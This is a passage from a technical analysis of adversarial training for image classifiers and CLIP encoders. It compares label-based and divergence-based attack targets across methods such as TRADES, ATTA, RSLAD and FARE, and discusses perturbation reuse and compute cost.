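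This is the PGD formula, except that the weights change between steps. After ten epochs, an image has received ten steps, each computed against a different version of the network.

Without step 5, the stored values would land on the wrong pixels. If training mirrors a cat picture in one epoch but not in the next, the values computed for the left ear would land on the right ear. The public code of Zheng and colleagues therefore loads padded images and uses a separate module to apply and reverse the random changes. The match between epochs is still imperfect. CIFAR-10 training usually pads each side by four pixels and crops a random 32 × 32 window, and two such windows share about 82% of their area on average. The remaining pixels in the new window received no attack step in the previous epoch.

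The reset removes steps computed against much older networks, but it also makes the strength of the attack rise and fall during training. With one step per epoch, an image has accumulated one step in the first epoch after a reset and ten by the last epoch before the next reset, an average of 5.5. The example command in the code tests a CIFAR-10 network saved at epoch 38, late in the fourth ten-epoch cycle.

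### Evidence that perturbations keep their strength

Reusing a perturbation only makes sense if it still harms the network in the next epoch. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples often fool networks with different settings or training data, and networks from neighbouring epochs of the same training run differ much less than that. Zheng and colleagues measured how much of a perturbation's effect carried over to later networks and found ratios above 0.93, where 1 would mean that the perturbation harms the later network as much as the one it was made against.

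They also tested whether steps from different epochs add up. On CIFAR-10, taking one step per epoch for ten epochs produced perturbations about as strong as those of a 12-step attack on a single network. Spreading the steps over changing weights therefore weakened the perturbations little, if at all.

Both results support reusing perturbations, but neither supports one attack loss over the other. Zheng and colleagues measured transferability only on networks from standard adversarial training, which uses the label attack, so their results don't establish the ratio for the divergence attack.

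### The argument for a fixed target

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- The natural prediction changes as training updates the weights.
- A stored divergence perturbation was the result of a search against the old natural prediction.
- The label never changes.
- Therefore, label-attack perturbations should keep more of their strength from one epoch to the next.

The premises are true, barring corrections to the labels. To see whether the conclusion follows, write $p_t$ for the natural prediction at epoch t and $q_t(\delta)$ for the prediction on the image with perturbation δ. The two attack losses at epoch t are

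$$-\log q_{t,y}(\delta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t \,\|\, q_t(\delta)\big)$$

Both losses change between epochs because $q_t$ changes, and the divergence also changes because its target $p_t$ does. The label attack removes this second source of change. Changes in $p_t$ can strengthen stored perturbations as well as weaken them, so removing these changes helps only if they are large and tend to weaken the perturbations.

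In the cat picture example, the natural prediction is (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) for cat, dog and bird, and a stored perturbation changes it to (0.40, 0.50, 0.10). The divergence is 0.21. If by the next epoch the network has become more confident about the clean picture and predicts (0.80, 0.12, 0.08), but its prediction on the perturbed picture is unchanged, the divergence rises to 0.37. The old perturbation is then more effective by the attack's measure, although only the target has moved.

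The argument is much stronger for images that the network misclassifies and then learns. In the misclassified example, the natural prediction was (0.30, 0.60, 0.10), and the divergence attack chose a perturbation that led to (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), with a divergence of 0.208. Suppose the network then learns to classify the clean image correctly, and its natural prediction becomes (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). If the perturbed prediction has not moved, the divergence falls to zero. The gradient is also zero there, so the resumed search has no starting advantage and no direction to follow. The label attack's perturbation led to (0.15, 0.75, 0.10), and its cross-entropy is still 1.897.

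These examples hold the perturbed prediction fixed, which is unrealistic because a weight update that changes the clean prediction will usually change the perturbed one too. They still suggest that a moving target should be most harmful for images whose predicted class changes between epochs. Such changes should be most common early in training and for images near the decision boundary. If the network classifies an image correctly and confidently in every epoch, $p_t$ stays close to the one-hot label, so the two targets are nearly the same.

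The transferability result also somewhat weakens the argument. If perturbations transfer with ratios above 0.93, networks in neighbouring epochs must respond similarly to perturbed images. They probably respond similarly to clean images too, in which case the natural prediction changes little in one epoch. It could still change substantially over the ten epochs between resets.

### The experiment with TRADES

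Zheng and colleagues tested the choice of attack loss by training TRADES with one-step ATTA on CIFAR-10, once with each attack:

| Attack loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the natural prediction | 85.95% | 52.08% |
| Cross-entropy to the label | 85.04% | 54.50% |

The label attack raised robust accuracy by 2.42 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.91. (The paper's text gives the gain as 2.48 points, which does not match its own table.)

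A gap of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues repeated TRADES runs on a ResNet-18, robust accuracy under PGD-20 had a spread of 0.07 to 0.33 points for β between 1 and 5. With that spread, two single runs would typically differ by at most about half a point, although one-step training with reuse may vary more.

The label attack also seems to improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy in TRADES. It gained about 2.7 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 1 to 2, with clean accuracy in a similar range, they gained about two points for each point lost. Raising β from 2 to 3 gained about one. The comparison is rough because the networks and training attacks differ, but it suggests that a larger β would not have given the divergence version the same result.

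So the label attack probably was the better choice for this recipe, at least under this test. That does not establish the reason.

### Other explanations for the gap

The label attack might work better with the TRADES training loss whether or not training reuses perturbations. Zheng and colleagues did not repeat the swap without reuse, so their experiment cannot rule this out. Gowal and colleagues made the swap with perturbations computed from scratch in ten steps, and the label attack did better by 0.85 points on CIFAR-10 alone. If that gain carried over, reuse could account for the remaining 1.6 or so of the 2.42 points. But Gowal and colleagues used a different network and a stronger test, and their result reversed when they added extra images.

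The test may also favour the label attack, because PGD-20 maximises cross-entropy to the label, the attack loss used in training only one of the two networks. When PGD-20 was run from 20 random starting points and an image counted as robust only if every run failed, the accuracy of the label-attack network fell from 54.50% to 52.90%. That 1.60-point drop is two thirds of the gap between the two attacks. The gap would shrink if the divergence-attack network lost less under the same test. A comparison under AutoAttack would be even more informative, since MART led TRADES under PGD-20 but trailed it under AutoAttack.

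A more specific explanation is that after each reset, when the divergence attack starts near the clean image, the starting noise determines whether its first step lowers or raises the network's confidence.

PGD-10 immediately takes nine more steps, which may correct a poor first one, whereas one-step ATTA trains the network on the result of the first step and takes the next step an epoch later. A wrong direction can also persist, as it did in the two-pixel example. If that happened across epochs, the network would train on a steadily easier cat picture until the next reset. The label attack avoids this because it moves away from "cat" from its first step.

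How much this matters depends on where the search starts after a reset. Starting from noise spread over the whole permitted range would give the divergence attack a larger and more varied gradient than starting from the tiny noise used in the original TRADES.

Zheng and colleagues report 35.52% robust accuracy for TRADES with a one-step attack and no reuse, 16.56 points below the divergence version with reuse. This fits the explanation above, because every step is a first step when perturbations are not reused. However, one-step label attacks can also fail badly without reuse, so the low figure is not specific to the divergence attack.

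The first-step explanation and the fixed-target argument imply opposite trends over the ten epochs between resets. If the first step is the problem, the divergence attack should be weakest right after a reset and catch up with the cross-entropy attack as steps accumulate. If stored perturbations go out of date, the two attacks should start out closer in strength, and the divergence attack should fall behind as it accumulates old steps. Recording the strength of both attacks in each epoch would be an easy way to find out which happens.

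### Had earlier work shown the divergence attack to be better?

Zheng and colleagues contrast their result with TRADES, remarking that Zhang and colleagues had shown the TRADES loss to be better. But the TRADES paper appears to contain no experiment that changes only the attack loss. If such an experiment had favored the TRADES loss, it would be strong evidence that reuse makes the difference, because switching to cross-entropy would then hurt without reuse and help with it.

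The TRADES paper's closest comparison is with an earlier method by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, which also adds a second term to the clean cross-entropy. That term compares the perturbed prediction with the label, while the TRADES term compares it with the natural prediction. Zhang and colleagues found that training with the earlier method's one-step attack gave no protection against PGD, so they replaced it with a multi-step label attack with the same step size and number of steps as TRADES. The resulting network reached 85.25% clean accuracy and 45.89% under PGD-20, while TRADES with β = 1 reached 88.64% and 49.14%.

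TRADES was better by more than three points on both measures, but the two methods differ in their training losses as well as their attacks. The comparison with adversarial logit pairing has the same problem, and Zhang and colleagues describe the differences there without reporting accuracies. The results of Gowal and colleagues suggest that TRADES's advantage comes from its training loss.

On CIFAR-10 without extra data, the label attack helped TRADES both with reuse and without it, so the results lack the contrast that would have supported the fixed-target argument. The gains differ only in size, 2.42 points against 0.85, and they come from two studies with different tests.

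### Later methods that reuse perturbations

Later work on reuse has kept the label attack and has mainly addressed catastrophic overfitting, a failure of one-step training in which accuracy against multi-step attacks suddenly falls to almost zero. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked how often the adversarial examples used in training fooled a ResNet-18 over 110 epochs on CIFAR-10. With a one-step attack from the clean image, both the attack's success rate and the model's robust accuracy collapsed at epoch 20. A random start delayed the collapse to epoch 74, and a two-step attack prevented it.

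Jia and colleagues reasoned that a two-step attack is a one-step attack with a better starting point, and that old perturbations could supply such a starting point for free. They tried three sources:

- The previous batch, so that each image starts from a perturbation made for some other image.
- The previous epoch, so that each image starts from its own last perturbation, as in ATTA.
- A running average of the signs of the image's own gradients over all previous epochs. Each epoch multiplies the weight of older gradients by 0.3, so a gradient from three epochs ago has less than 3% of the weight of the current one.

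They also regularised the training loss by penalising the squared distance between the predictions on the starting point and on the finished adversarial example. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the most robust point of training. A dash means they reported no result.

| Starting point | CIFAR-10, no regulariser | CIFAR-10, with regulariser | CIFAR-100, with regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
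| Random noise | 37.07% | 46.80% | – |
| Other images, previous batch | 43.30% | 47.47% | 23.63% |
| Same image, previous epoch | 43.39% | 47.94% | 24.39% |
| Same image, running average | 43.99% | 49.00% | 25.67% |

Without the regulariser, old perturbations improved on random noise by more than six points, and those made for other images came within 0.09 points of the image's own. This result is hard to reconcile with the explanation that reuse works because each image's perturbation keeps its strength, since a perturbation made for a truck, against the label "truck", contains no progress towards fooling the network about a cat.

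Transferability may still matter despite this comparison. The previous batch's perturbations come from a network only one update old, while the image's own are an epoch old, so freshness may partly make up for using perturbations made for other images. The image's own perturbations were ahead by 0.76 points at the end of training without the regulariser, and by 0.47 and 0.76 points in two comparisons with it, but they were 0.34 points behind at the end of training on CIFAR-10 with the regulariser. These appear to be single runs, and differences this small could be chance. Most of the benefit in this setting seems to come from starting at a large, structured perturbation of any kind, and a moving target would have little effect on that benefit.

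Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, give a different reason for reuse. Their method, ATAS, takes smaller steps on images with large gradients, because they found that these are more likely to trigger catastrophic overfitting. A small step from a random start cannot reach every permitted perturbation, but reuse lets the steps accumulate over epochs so that they can.

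They also retested ATTA, using the label for both the attack and the training loss, and measured robustness with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10:

| Training method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-28-10, clean | WideResNet-28-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10, no reuse | 80.13% | 45.97% | 85.00% | 51.27% |
| One step, random start | 83.99% | 42.95% | 80.21% | 0.00% |
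| ATTA | 82.16% | 42.51% | 85.90% | 46.84% |
| ATAS | 81.22% | 45.38% | 85.96% | 48.72% |

ATTA was 3.5 to 4.4 points less robust than training with PGD-10, even though its perturbations matched the strength of a 12-step attack after ten epochs. One likely reason is that the perturbations are much weaker in the first epochs after each reset. On the smaller network, ATTA was no better than training with a single step from a random start. On the larger one, it remained robust, while the single-step method led to catastrophic overfitting.

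Huang and colleagues' ImageNet experiments also suggest that reused perturbations need not be exact. Storing a full-size perturbation for every image would have taken too much memory, so they shrank each one from 224 × 224 to 32 × 32 pixels, keeping about 2% of the values, and enlarged it again in the next epoch. With a ResNet-18 and a perturbation limit of 2/255, ATTA still reached 36.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 33.28% for one step from a random start.

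None of these comparisons includes a divergence attack. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) continues to use starting points from the previous epoch and from the running average, arguing that they use more of an image's history. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues write the update rules for all three starting points with the true label. *SORA* (2026) also uses the label but returns to a random start for every batch. It attributes catastrophic overfitting to perturbations that vary too little in size and direction, and it randomises the step size for each pixel value. It carries only a running estimate of how linear the loss is from one batch to the next, and uses this estimate to set the range of step sizes.

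The common use of the label attack in methods that reuse perturbations is not independent support for the fixed-target argument, because these methods build on standard adversarial training, where the label attack is the default, and it was not chosen by testing it against the divergence attack. In its present form, ATAS might not work with the divergence attack. Its formula gives the largest possible step, 16/255, to an image with almost no gradient, and the divergence attack has almost no gradient near any clean image.

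### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A direct test would first measure how well each attack's perturbations transfer to later epochs. An experimenter would save the network at every epoch, use each attack loss to make perturbations against one saved network, and apply them unchanged to the networks from the next ten epochs. The experimenter would do this for networks trained with each attack, because a network may respond differently to the attack it trained on.

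A ratio of raw losses would overstate how much effect the label attack's perturbations retain, because cross-entropy is above zero even without a perturbation. In the first cat example, it is 0.36 on the clean picture and 0.92 on the perturbed one, so a perturbation that had lost all its effect would still have a ratio of 0.39, compared with zero for the divergence. Subtracting the clean loss removes this bias. Counting the correctly classified images that the perturbations still cause the model to misclassify gives a common scale for both attacks.

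If label-attack perturbations do last longer, training runs would still be needed to test whether this explains the difference in robustness. They would start from the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, with the TRADES training loss throughout and one step per epoch. Three changes to this comparison would distinguish between the explanations, and the table gives the expected effect of each on the label attack's lead.

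| Change | If the moving target is the cause | If the first step is the cause | If the label attack is better regardless of reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps from scratch in every epoch, no reuse | Lead disappears | Lead shrinks | Lead remains |
| Divergence attack keeps the natural prediction from the last reset as its target | Lead shrinks | Lead remains | Lead remains |
| Divergence attack uses the label for its first step after each reset | Lead remains | Lead shrinks | Lead remains |

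Keeping an old natural prediction is the most direct test of the argument, because it keeps the target fixed without introducing the label. But the old prediction also preserves old mistakes, so if the label attack's lead shrank, that would be stronger evidence for the argument than a lead that didn't shrink would be against it. A fourth variant could start the attack on each image from another image's perturbation, as Jia and colleagues did. If the label attack's lead stayed the same, carrying over each image's own perturbation could not be the cause.

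The results should be measured with AutoAttack, and each setting needs several runs. If robust accuracy varies by about 0.33 points between runs, the difference between the label attack's lead with reuse and its lead without reuse depends on four networks and has a spread of about 0.66 points. Three runs of each network would reduce the spread to about 0.38 points, which is enough to detect a difference of 1.6 points. Zheng and colleagues' code would be a practical base because it extends the TRADES code and already has separate configurations for TRADES and standard adversarial training.

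## Targets that are neither the label nor the current prediction

The label attack's target is a single class that stays the same throughout training, whereas the divergence attack's target is a full set of probabilities that changes with every weight update. Because the targets differ in both form and stability, comparing the two attacks doesn't show which difference matters. Other methods combine these properties differently, usually because labels are missing or a better network is available to learn from.

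*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) trains on unlabelled images, with targets from a separate classifier or from the network's current predictions. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) takes its targets from a larger, already robust network. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) takes its targets from the original version of the network it fine-tunes. The table sorts these methods and some earlier ones by attack target only, because several use a different target in the training loss.

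| | One class | Full vector |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed during training | True label (standard adversarial training, TeCoA); pseudo-label from a separate classifier (UAT-FT, robust self-training with a label attack) | Frozen teacher's clean prediction (RSLAD); frozen original network's clean embedding (FARE) |
| Moves with the weights | Class the network currently predicts (UAT-OT, A3T) | Natural prediction (TRADES, virtual adversarial training) |

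### Pseudo-labels and online targets

Uesato and colleagues wanted to know whether unlabelled images could replace labelled ones in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 they kept 4,000 labels and treated up to 32,000 other training images as unlabelled. They call their approach unsupervised adversarial training (UAT) and tried two kinds of target:

- Fixed targets (UAT-FT). A base classifier learns from the labelled images in the ordinary way and then assigns a class, or pseudo-label, to each unlabelled image. Adversarial training treats the pseudo-label as the true label.
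- Online targets (UAT-OT). The training loss on unlabelled images is the KL divergence from the network's current clean prediction to its perturbed one.

UAT++ uses the sum of the two losses. Training on the 4,000 labelled images alone gave 32.5% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. With all 32,000 unlabelled images added, UAT-OT improved on this by 12.9 points. UAT-FT did significantly better than UAT-OT, and UAT++ reached 54.1%. A network trained with the true labels of all 36,000 images reached 55.5%. On SVHN, fixed and online targets performed about equally well.

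UAT-FT's better result on CIFAR-10 may not be due to its fixed attack target, because its training loss also differs from UAT-OT's. UAT-FT trains on cross-entropy to one class, while UAT-OT trains on a divergence between full predictions. By the end of training, the UAT-FT network predicted the pseudo-label for nearly every training image, even under attack, so attacking its current prediction would almost always have meant attacking the same class. At that stage, at least, the training loss is a more likely source of the difference than the attack target.

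UAT-OT doesn't use the divergence attack either, although its formula suggests that it does. Uesato and colleagues explain in an appendix that they attacked the class the network currently predicted, because this worked better than maximising the divergence. They suspected that the divergence attack did worse because of the two problems described earlier, the zero gradient at the clean image and a random start that sends the search towards higher confidence. UAT++ reuses the perturbation made against the pseudo-label for its divergence term, so its attack target on unlabelled images is always fixed.

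A fixed target need not be very accurate. In another experiment, Uesato and colleagues trained base classifiers on fewer and fewer images, so that between 7% and 48% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. Robust accuracy stayed roughly level until 23% were wrong. With 48% wrong, it was still 6.3 points above the best result without unlabelled images. In ordinary training, by contrast, clean accuracy fell by about 0.78 points for each percentage-point increase in wrong pseudo-labels. Uesato and colleagues infer that the unlabelled images mainly teach the network to keep its prediction stable around each image, which doesn't require the prediction to be right. If so, the true label's accuracy is a weaker argument for the label attack than it first appears.

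These comparisons use a 20-step attack. In a larger experiment with 200,000 unlabelled images, UAT++ beat TRADES by 5.07 points under that attack, but by only 0.77 points under a stronger one that targeted each wrong class in turn. The gap between fixed and online targets might also shrink under the stronger attack.

### Robust self-training

Robust self-training follows the same two steps as UAT-FT. An ordinary classifier supplies the pseudo-labels, and a second network is then adversarially trained on the labelled and pseudo-labelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* tested this on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and a WideResNet-28-10. It also includes robust consistency training, a baseline whose target changes during training. This baseline uses the same unlabelled images but only penalises differences between the network's own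 clean and perturbed predictions on them.

| Method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Robust consistency training | Yes | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Self-training with standard adversarial training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

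Self-training with TRADES beat consistency training by 6.5 points of clean accuracy and 6.6 points of robust accuracy. The gain may have nothing to do with the attack, because self-training also uses pseudo-labels to train the network to classify the clean versions of 500,000 images, which consistency training does not do.

The paper's theory supports this reading. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the paper proves that self-training never has a higher clean error than the standard model that supplied the pseudo-labels, and that its robust error equals its clean error. In the version the theorem covers, the pseudo-labels appear only in the clean loss, and the robustness condition is that a perturbation must not change the model's own prediction. A fixed target can therefore remove the trade-off between clean and robust error in this setting without being the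 attack target.

### A frozen robust teacher

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher, which is usually larger. In robust soft-label distillation (RSLAD), Zi and colleagues use a teacher that has already been through adversarial training and keep its weights frozen. Let t be the teacher's prediction on the clean image, and p and q the student's predictions on the clean and perturbed images. With the divergence in its usual order, the two losses are

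$$\text{attack: } \max_{\delta}\, \mathrm{KL}(t \,\|\, q), \qquad \text{training: } \min_\theta\, (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(t \,\|\, p) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(t \,\|\, q)$$

The weight α balances the clean and perturbed images. Neither loss uses the true label.

The gradient of the attack loss with respect to the logits is q − t. At the clean image this equals p − t, so the attack has a nonzero gradient from the first step unless the student already matches the teacher exactly. Zi and colleagues still add the same small starting noise as TRADES.

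A good teacher also changes which perturbation the attack chooses for a misclassified image. In the earlier example, the student's natural prediction for a cat picture was (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) for cat, dog and bird, and a perturbation could change it to u = (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) or v = (0.15, 0.75, 0.10). The divergence attack chose u, which corrected the mistake. If a teacher predicts (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), the divergence from the teacher's prediction is 0.027 at u and 0.814 at v, so the attack chooses v, as the label attack does.

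When the student is more confident than the teacher, an attack that maximizes the loss against the teacher's prediction can still start by making the student more confident in the true class. If the student's clean prediction p is (0.80, 0.12, 0.08) and the teacher's prediction t is (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p − t = (0.10, −0.08, −0.02). The attack therefore starts by raising the logit for cat, the true class, whereas an attack on the label would lower it.

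Zi and colleagues tested the attack loss separately. They compared RSLAD with adversarially robust distillation (ARD), an earlier method that uses a label attack. ARD's training loss combines cross-entropy to the label on the clean image with the divergence between the student's prediction on the perturbed image and the teacher's prediction. Each run trained a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs, using a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES as the teacher.

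| Training loss | Attack target | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | True label | 84.40% | 49.70% |
| ARD | Teacher's prediction | 84.70% | 50.35% |
| RSLAD | True label | 84.44% | 49.94% |
| RSLAD | Teacher's prediction | 83.38% | 51.49% |

Attacking the teacher's prediction instead of the label raised robust accuracy by 0.65 points with ARD's training loss and by 1.55 points with RSLAD's. The paper doesn't report the spread between runs. If it was close to what Gowal and colleagues measured, the 1.55-point gain is well beyond chance and the 0.65-point gain is less certain. Clean accuracy also fell by 1.06 points with RSLAD's loss, so some of the larger gain may be the ordinary trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

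Both attack targets in this experiment are fixed, so it doesn't directly test moving targets, but it is relevant to the effect of using a full vector as the target. Gowal and colleagues found that the label attack beat the divergence attack under the TRADES training loss on CIFAR-10 alone. In this experiment, a full vector beat the label under both training losses. The divergence attack therefore probably didn't do worse in their experiment just because its target was a full vector.

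RSLAD's robustness depends heavily on which fixed vector it uses as the target. Zi and colleagues also ran it with two other vectors in place of the robust teacher's predictions. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 51.49% to 42.87% with predictions from an ordinarily trained teacher, and to 47.88% with smoothed labels, which give the correct class most of the probability and divide the rest equally. Clean accuracy was higher in both cases, at 85.02% and 85.67%. These runs changed the target in both the attack and the training loss, so they don't show how much of the drop in robustness came from the attack alone.

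*On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) mixed the true labels back into RSLAD and found a related trade-off. More weight on the true labels raised the student's clean accuracy, and more weight on the teacher's predictions raised its robustness. The trade-off held for both ordinary and robust teachers.

Another RSLAD experiment comes closer to comparing a moving target with a fixed one. Zi and colleagues used a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES as the teacher for another ResNet-18, and the student became more robust than its teacher. The teacher had learned from its own changing predictions, while the student learned from the finished teacher's frozen ones. But the student also had good predictions to learn from in its first epoch, when a network training with TRADES has only poor ones. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of freezing the target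 from the effect of improving it.

### Labels and embeddings in image-text models

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings. To classify an image, it compares the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the phrase with the highest cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. It can do this for classes it was never trained to recognise, which is called zero-shot classification, but small perturbations to the image almost always make it pick the wrong class.

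TeCoA, the first method for making CLIP robust in this way, applies standard adversarial training to the image encoder. The similarities to the 1,000 ImageNet class names serve as logits, and a label attack maximises cross-entropy to the correct one. Schlarmann and colleagues proposed FARE, which needs neither labels nor text:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\| \phi_\theta(x+\delta) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x) \big\|_2^2 \right]$$

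Here $\phi_\theta$ is the encoder in training and $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is a frozen copy of the original. The two are identical when fine-tuning starts, so the attack has zero gradient at the clean image, as the divergence attack does. The gradient there becomes nonzero once the weights have changed.

Schlarmann and colleagues had two objections to TeCoA. Its loss uses only the ImageNet class names, so fine-tuning may distort the embeddings of everything else. The loss also relies on cosine similarity, which ignores an embedding's length, so fine-tuning can change the length even though language models that take CLIP embeddings as input use it. They prove that keeping an image's embedding close to the original also keeps its cosine similarity to any text close to the original.

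They fine-tuned a large CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14, on ImageNet for two epochs with each method, using PGD-10 and a perturbation limit of 2/255 or 4/255. They then tested the encoders on ImageNet and 13 zero-shot datasets with two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks.

| Method and training limit | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, 2/255 | Zero-shot, 4/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% | 37.3% |
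| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 16.6% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% | 44.3% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 33.3% |

On ImageNet, whose labels TeCoA had seen in training, TeCoA was far more robust than FARE. On the zero-shot datasets, FARE kept about seven points more clean accuracy at each training limit. FARE trained at 4/255 also beat TeCoA trained at 2/255 on all three zero-shot measures, so FARE's advantage there is not just the result of trading robustness for clean accuracy.

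FARE's lead of 0.5 points over TeCoA at 4/255 is less reliable. It comes almost entirely from PCAM, a two-class set of medical images on which even the original CLIP performs close to chance. Without PCAM, FARE averages 31.0% and TeCoA 30.9%.

The difference was clearer when the encoders supplied images to a language model. LLaVA, which answers questions about images and captions them, averaged 65.0 on clean images with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 and 55.2 with the TeCoA encoder trained at the same limit. Under attack at that limit, the averages were 26.3 for FARE and 24.0 for TeCoA. FARE had trained the encoder to preserve the embeddings that LLaVA already relied on.

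Later studies retested both methods while proposing successors. They all found that FARE preserves more clean accuracy, but they disagree about robustness. The table gives their zero-shot averages. For these, *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) used the 4/255 limit, while *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) and *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 1/255.

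| Study | Test attack | Clean, TeCoA | Clean, FARE | Robust, TeCoA | Robust, FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseda and colleagues | AutoAttack | 43.3% | 50.3% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* | PGD-100 | 53.58% | 58.29% | 31.29% | 30.86% |
| Xing and colleagues | AutoAttack | 51.35% | 59.45% | 32.17% | 20.97% |

PCAM again affects the first row. FARE scored 48.0% on PCAM both with and without the attack, as a network that gave every image the same answer might. Without PCAM, TeCoA is ahead by 1.2 points.

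The 11-point gap that Xing and colleagues found is too large for one dataset to explain, and their test didn't include PCAM. They generated training examples with only two PGD steps, while Schlarmann and colleagues used ten. A short search may hurt FARE more because its gradient is zero or small near the clean image early in fine-tuning, but Xing and colleagues didn't test this.

Waseda and colleagues also compared the attacks themselves. They perturbed 10,000 ImageNet images with each attack and measured each perturbed image's cosine similarity to the original image, its class name and a detailed caption.

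| Attack | Original image | Class name | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| Label (TeCoA) | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| Embedding (FARE) | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |
| Embedding and label | 0.404 | 0.099 | 0.155 |
| Embedding and caption | 0.370 | 0.171 | 0.091 |

The label attack moved images further from their class names than the embedding attack did, while the embedding attack moved them further from the original images and the captions. This fits the accuracy results, where TeCoA was strongest on the classes it trained on and FARE better preserved other abilities. Training on the combined embedding and label losses gave 49.7% clean and 23.3% robust accuracy on the zero-shot datasets. Using captions instead of labels raised these to 51.6% and 25.8%. But on the larger ViT-L/14, the caption method's average robustness was 24.66%, slightly below FARE's 25.53%, again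 because of PCAM.

TeCoA and FARE differ in their training losses as well as their attacks, and Xing and colleagues provide evidence that the training loss alone can produce part of FARE's advantage, its higher clean accuracy. Their method attacks the match between web images and their captions. They kept this attack and added a training penalty on changes in the image embedding, measured against both the original encoder and the current clean embedding. Clean accuracy rose from 54.27% to 57.50%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed, from 34.94% to 35.01%. A similar penalty on changes in the predictions raised robust accuracy to 37.40% and lowered clean accuracy slightly.

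Other recent successors also report gains over FARE without isolating the effect of the attack target. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports clean accuracy 2.5 points higher on average. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the original text encoder to set how strongly it restricts changes in each image's embedding. TeCoA and FARE both have fixed attack targets, so testing a moving one would require a version of FARE that computes the attack loss against the current encoder's clean embedding but keeps the frozen encoder's embedding in the training loss.

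## What each attack costs to compute

For the same number of steps, the divergence attack takes slightly more compute than the label attack because it also uses the natural prediction. Computing that prediction once per batch adds about 3% to the compute for a ten-step TRADES update, while recomputing it at every step adds nearly 30%. The number of steps affects training time much more than the choice of attack loss does.

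### Counting passes through the network

A forward pass runs a batch of images through the network to get predictions, and a backward pass works back through the layers to get gradients. Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass on the perturbed images, so a label attack with k steps takes k of each.

The divergence attack takes the same passes and also needs the natural prediction. The weights stay fixed during the search, so one forward pass on the clean images is enough for all k steps. The Torchattacks version computes the clean logits once, before its loop starts.

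A TRADES loop posted on the PyTorch forum, in the thread *Different behavior of auto grad on PyTorch1.0 and >=1.1*, runs the clean images through the network again at every step, so a k-step attack needs k extra forward passes instead of one. The loop comes from a user's file called trades.py and starts from the same noise of 0.001 as the published algorithm, so the code that Zhang and colleagues released probably recomputes the prediction too. *SORA* lists only 12 forward passes per batch for ten-step TRADES, which is possible only if the code stores the prediction.

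### Why the clean images need no backward pass

The natural prediction p does not depend on the perturbation, so the code can treat it as constant, just as it treats the label in the label attack.

*Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, which introduced ATTA, gives the label attack's smaller computational graph as a second reason to use it. A computational graph is the record that software such as PyTorch keeps of a forward pass, including the layer outputs needed for the backward pass. The KL divergence compares two predictions from the network, so code that computes them together may record two forward passes.

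The loop on the forum does this. It requests a gradient only for the perturbed image, so the backward pass skips the clean half of the graph, but the loop still uses time to run the clean forward pass and memory to record it. If the code stores p as a constant, the graph is essentially the same size as the label attack's, and on CIFAR-10 the stored prediction takes ten numbers per image. The saving that Zheng and colleagues mention therefore depends mostly on the implementation, and they did not compare the two attack losses' running times.

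### Adding the weight update

To compute the training loss and update the weights, standard adversarial training runs one forward and one backward pass on the perturbed images. TRADES also requires both passes on the clean images, whichever attack generated the perturbed ones.

The table gives the total compute per batch, measured in forward passes. A backward pass is assumed to take as much compute as two forward passes, because it computes gradients for both the inputs and the weights of each layer. The totals exclude other work, such as loading data.

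| Training loss | Attack | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Label | 6 | 33 |
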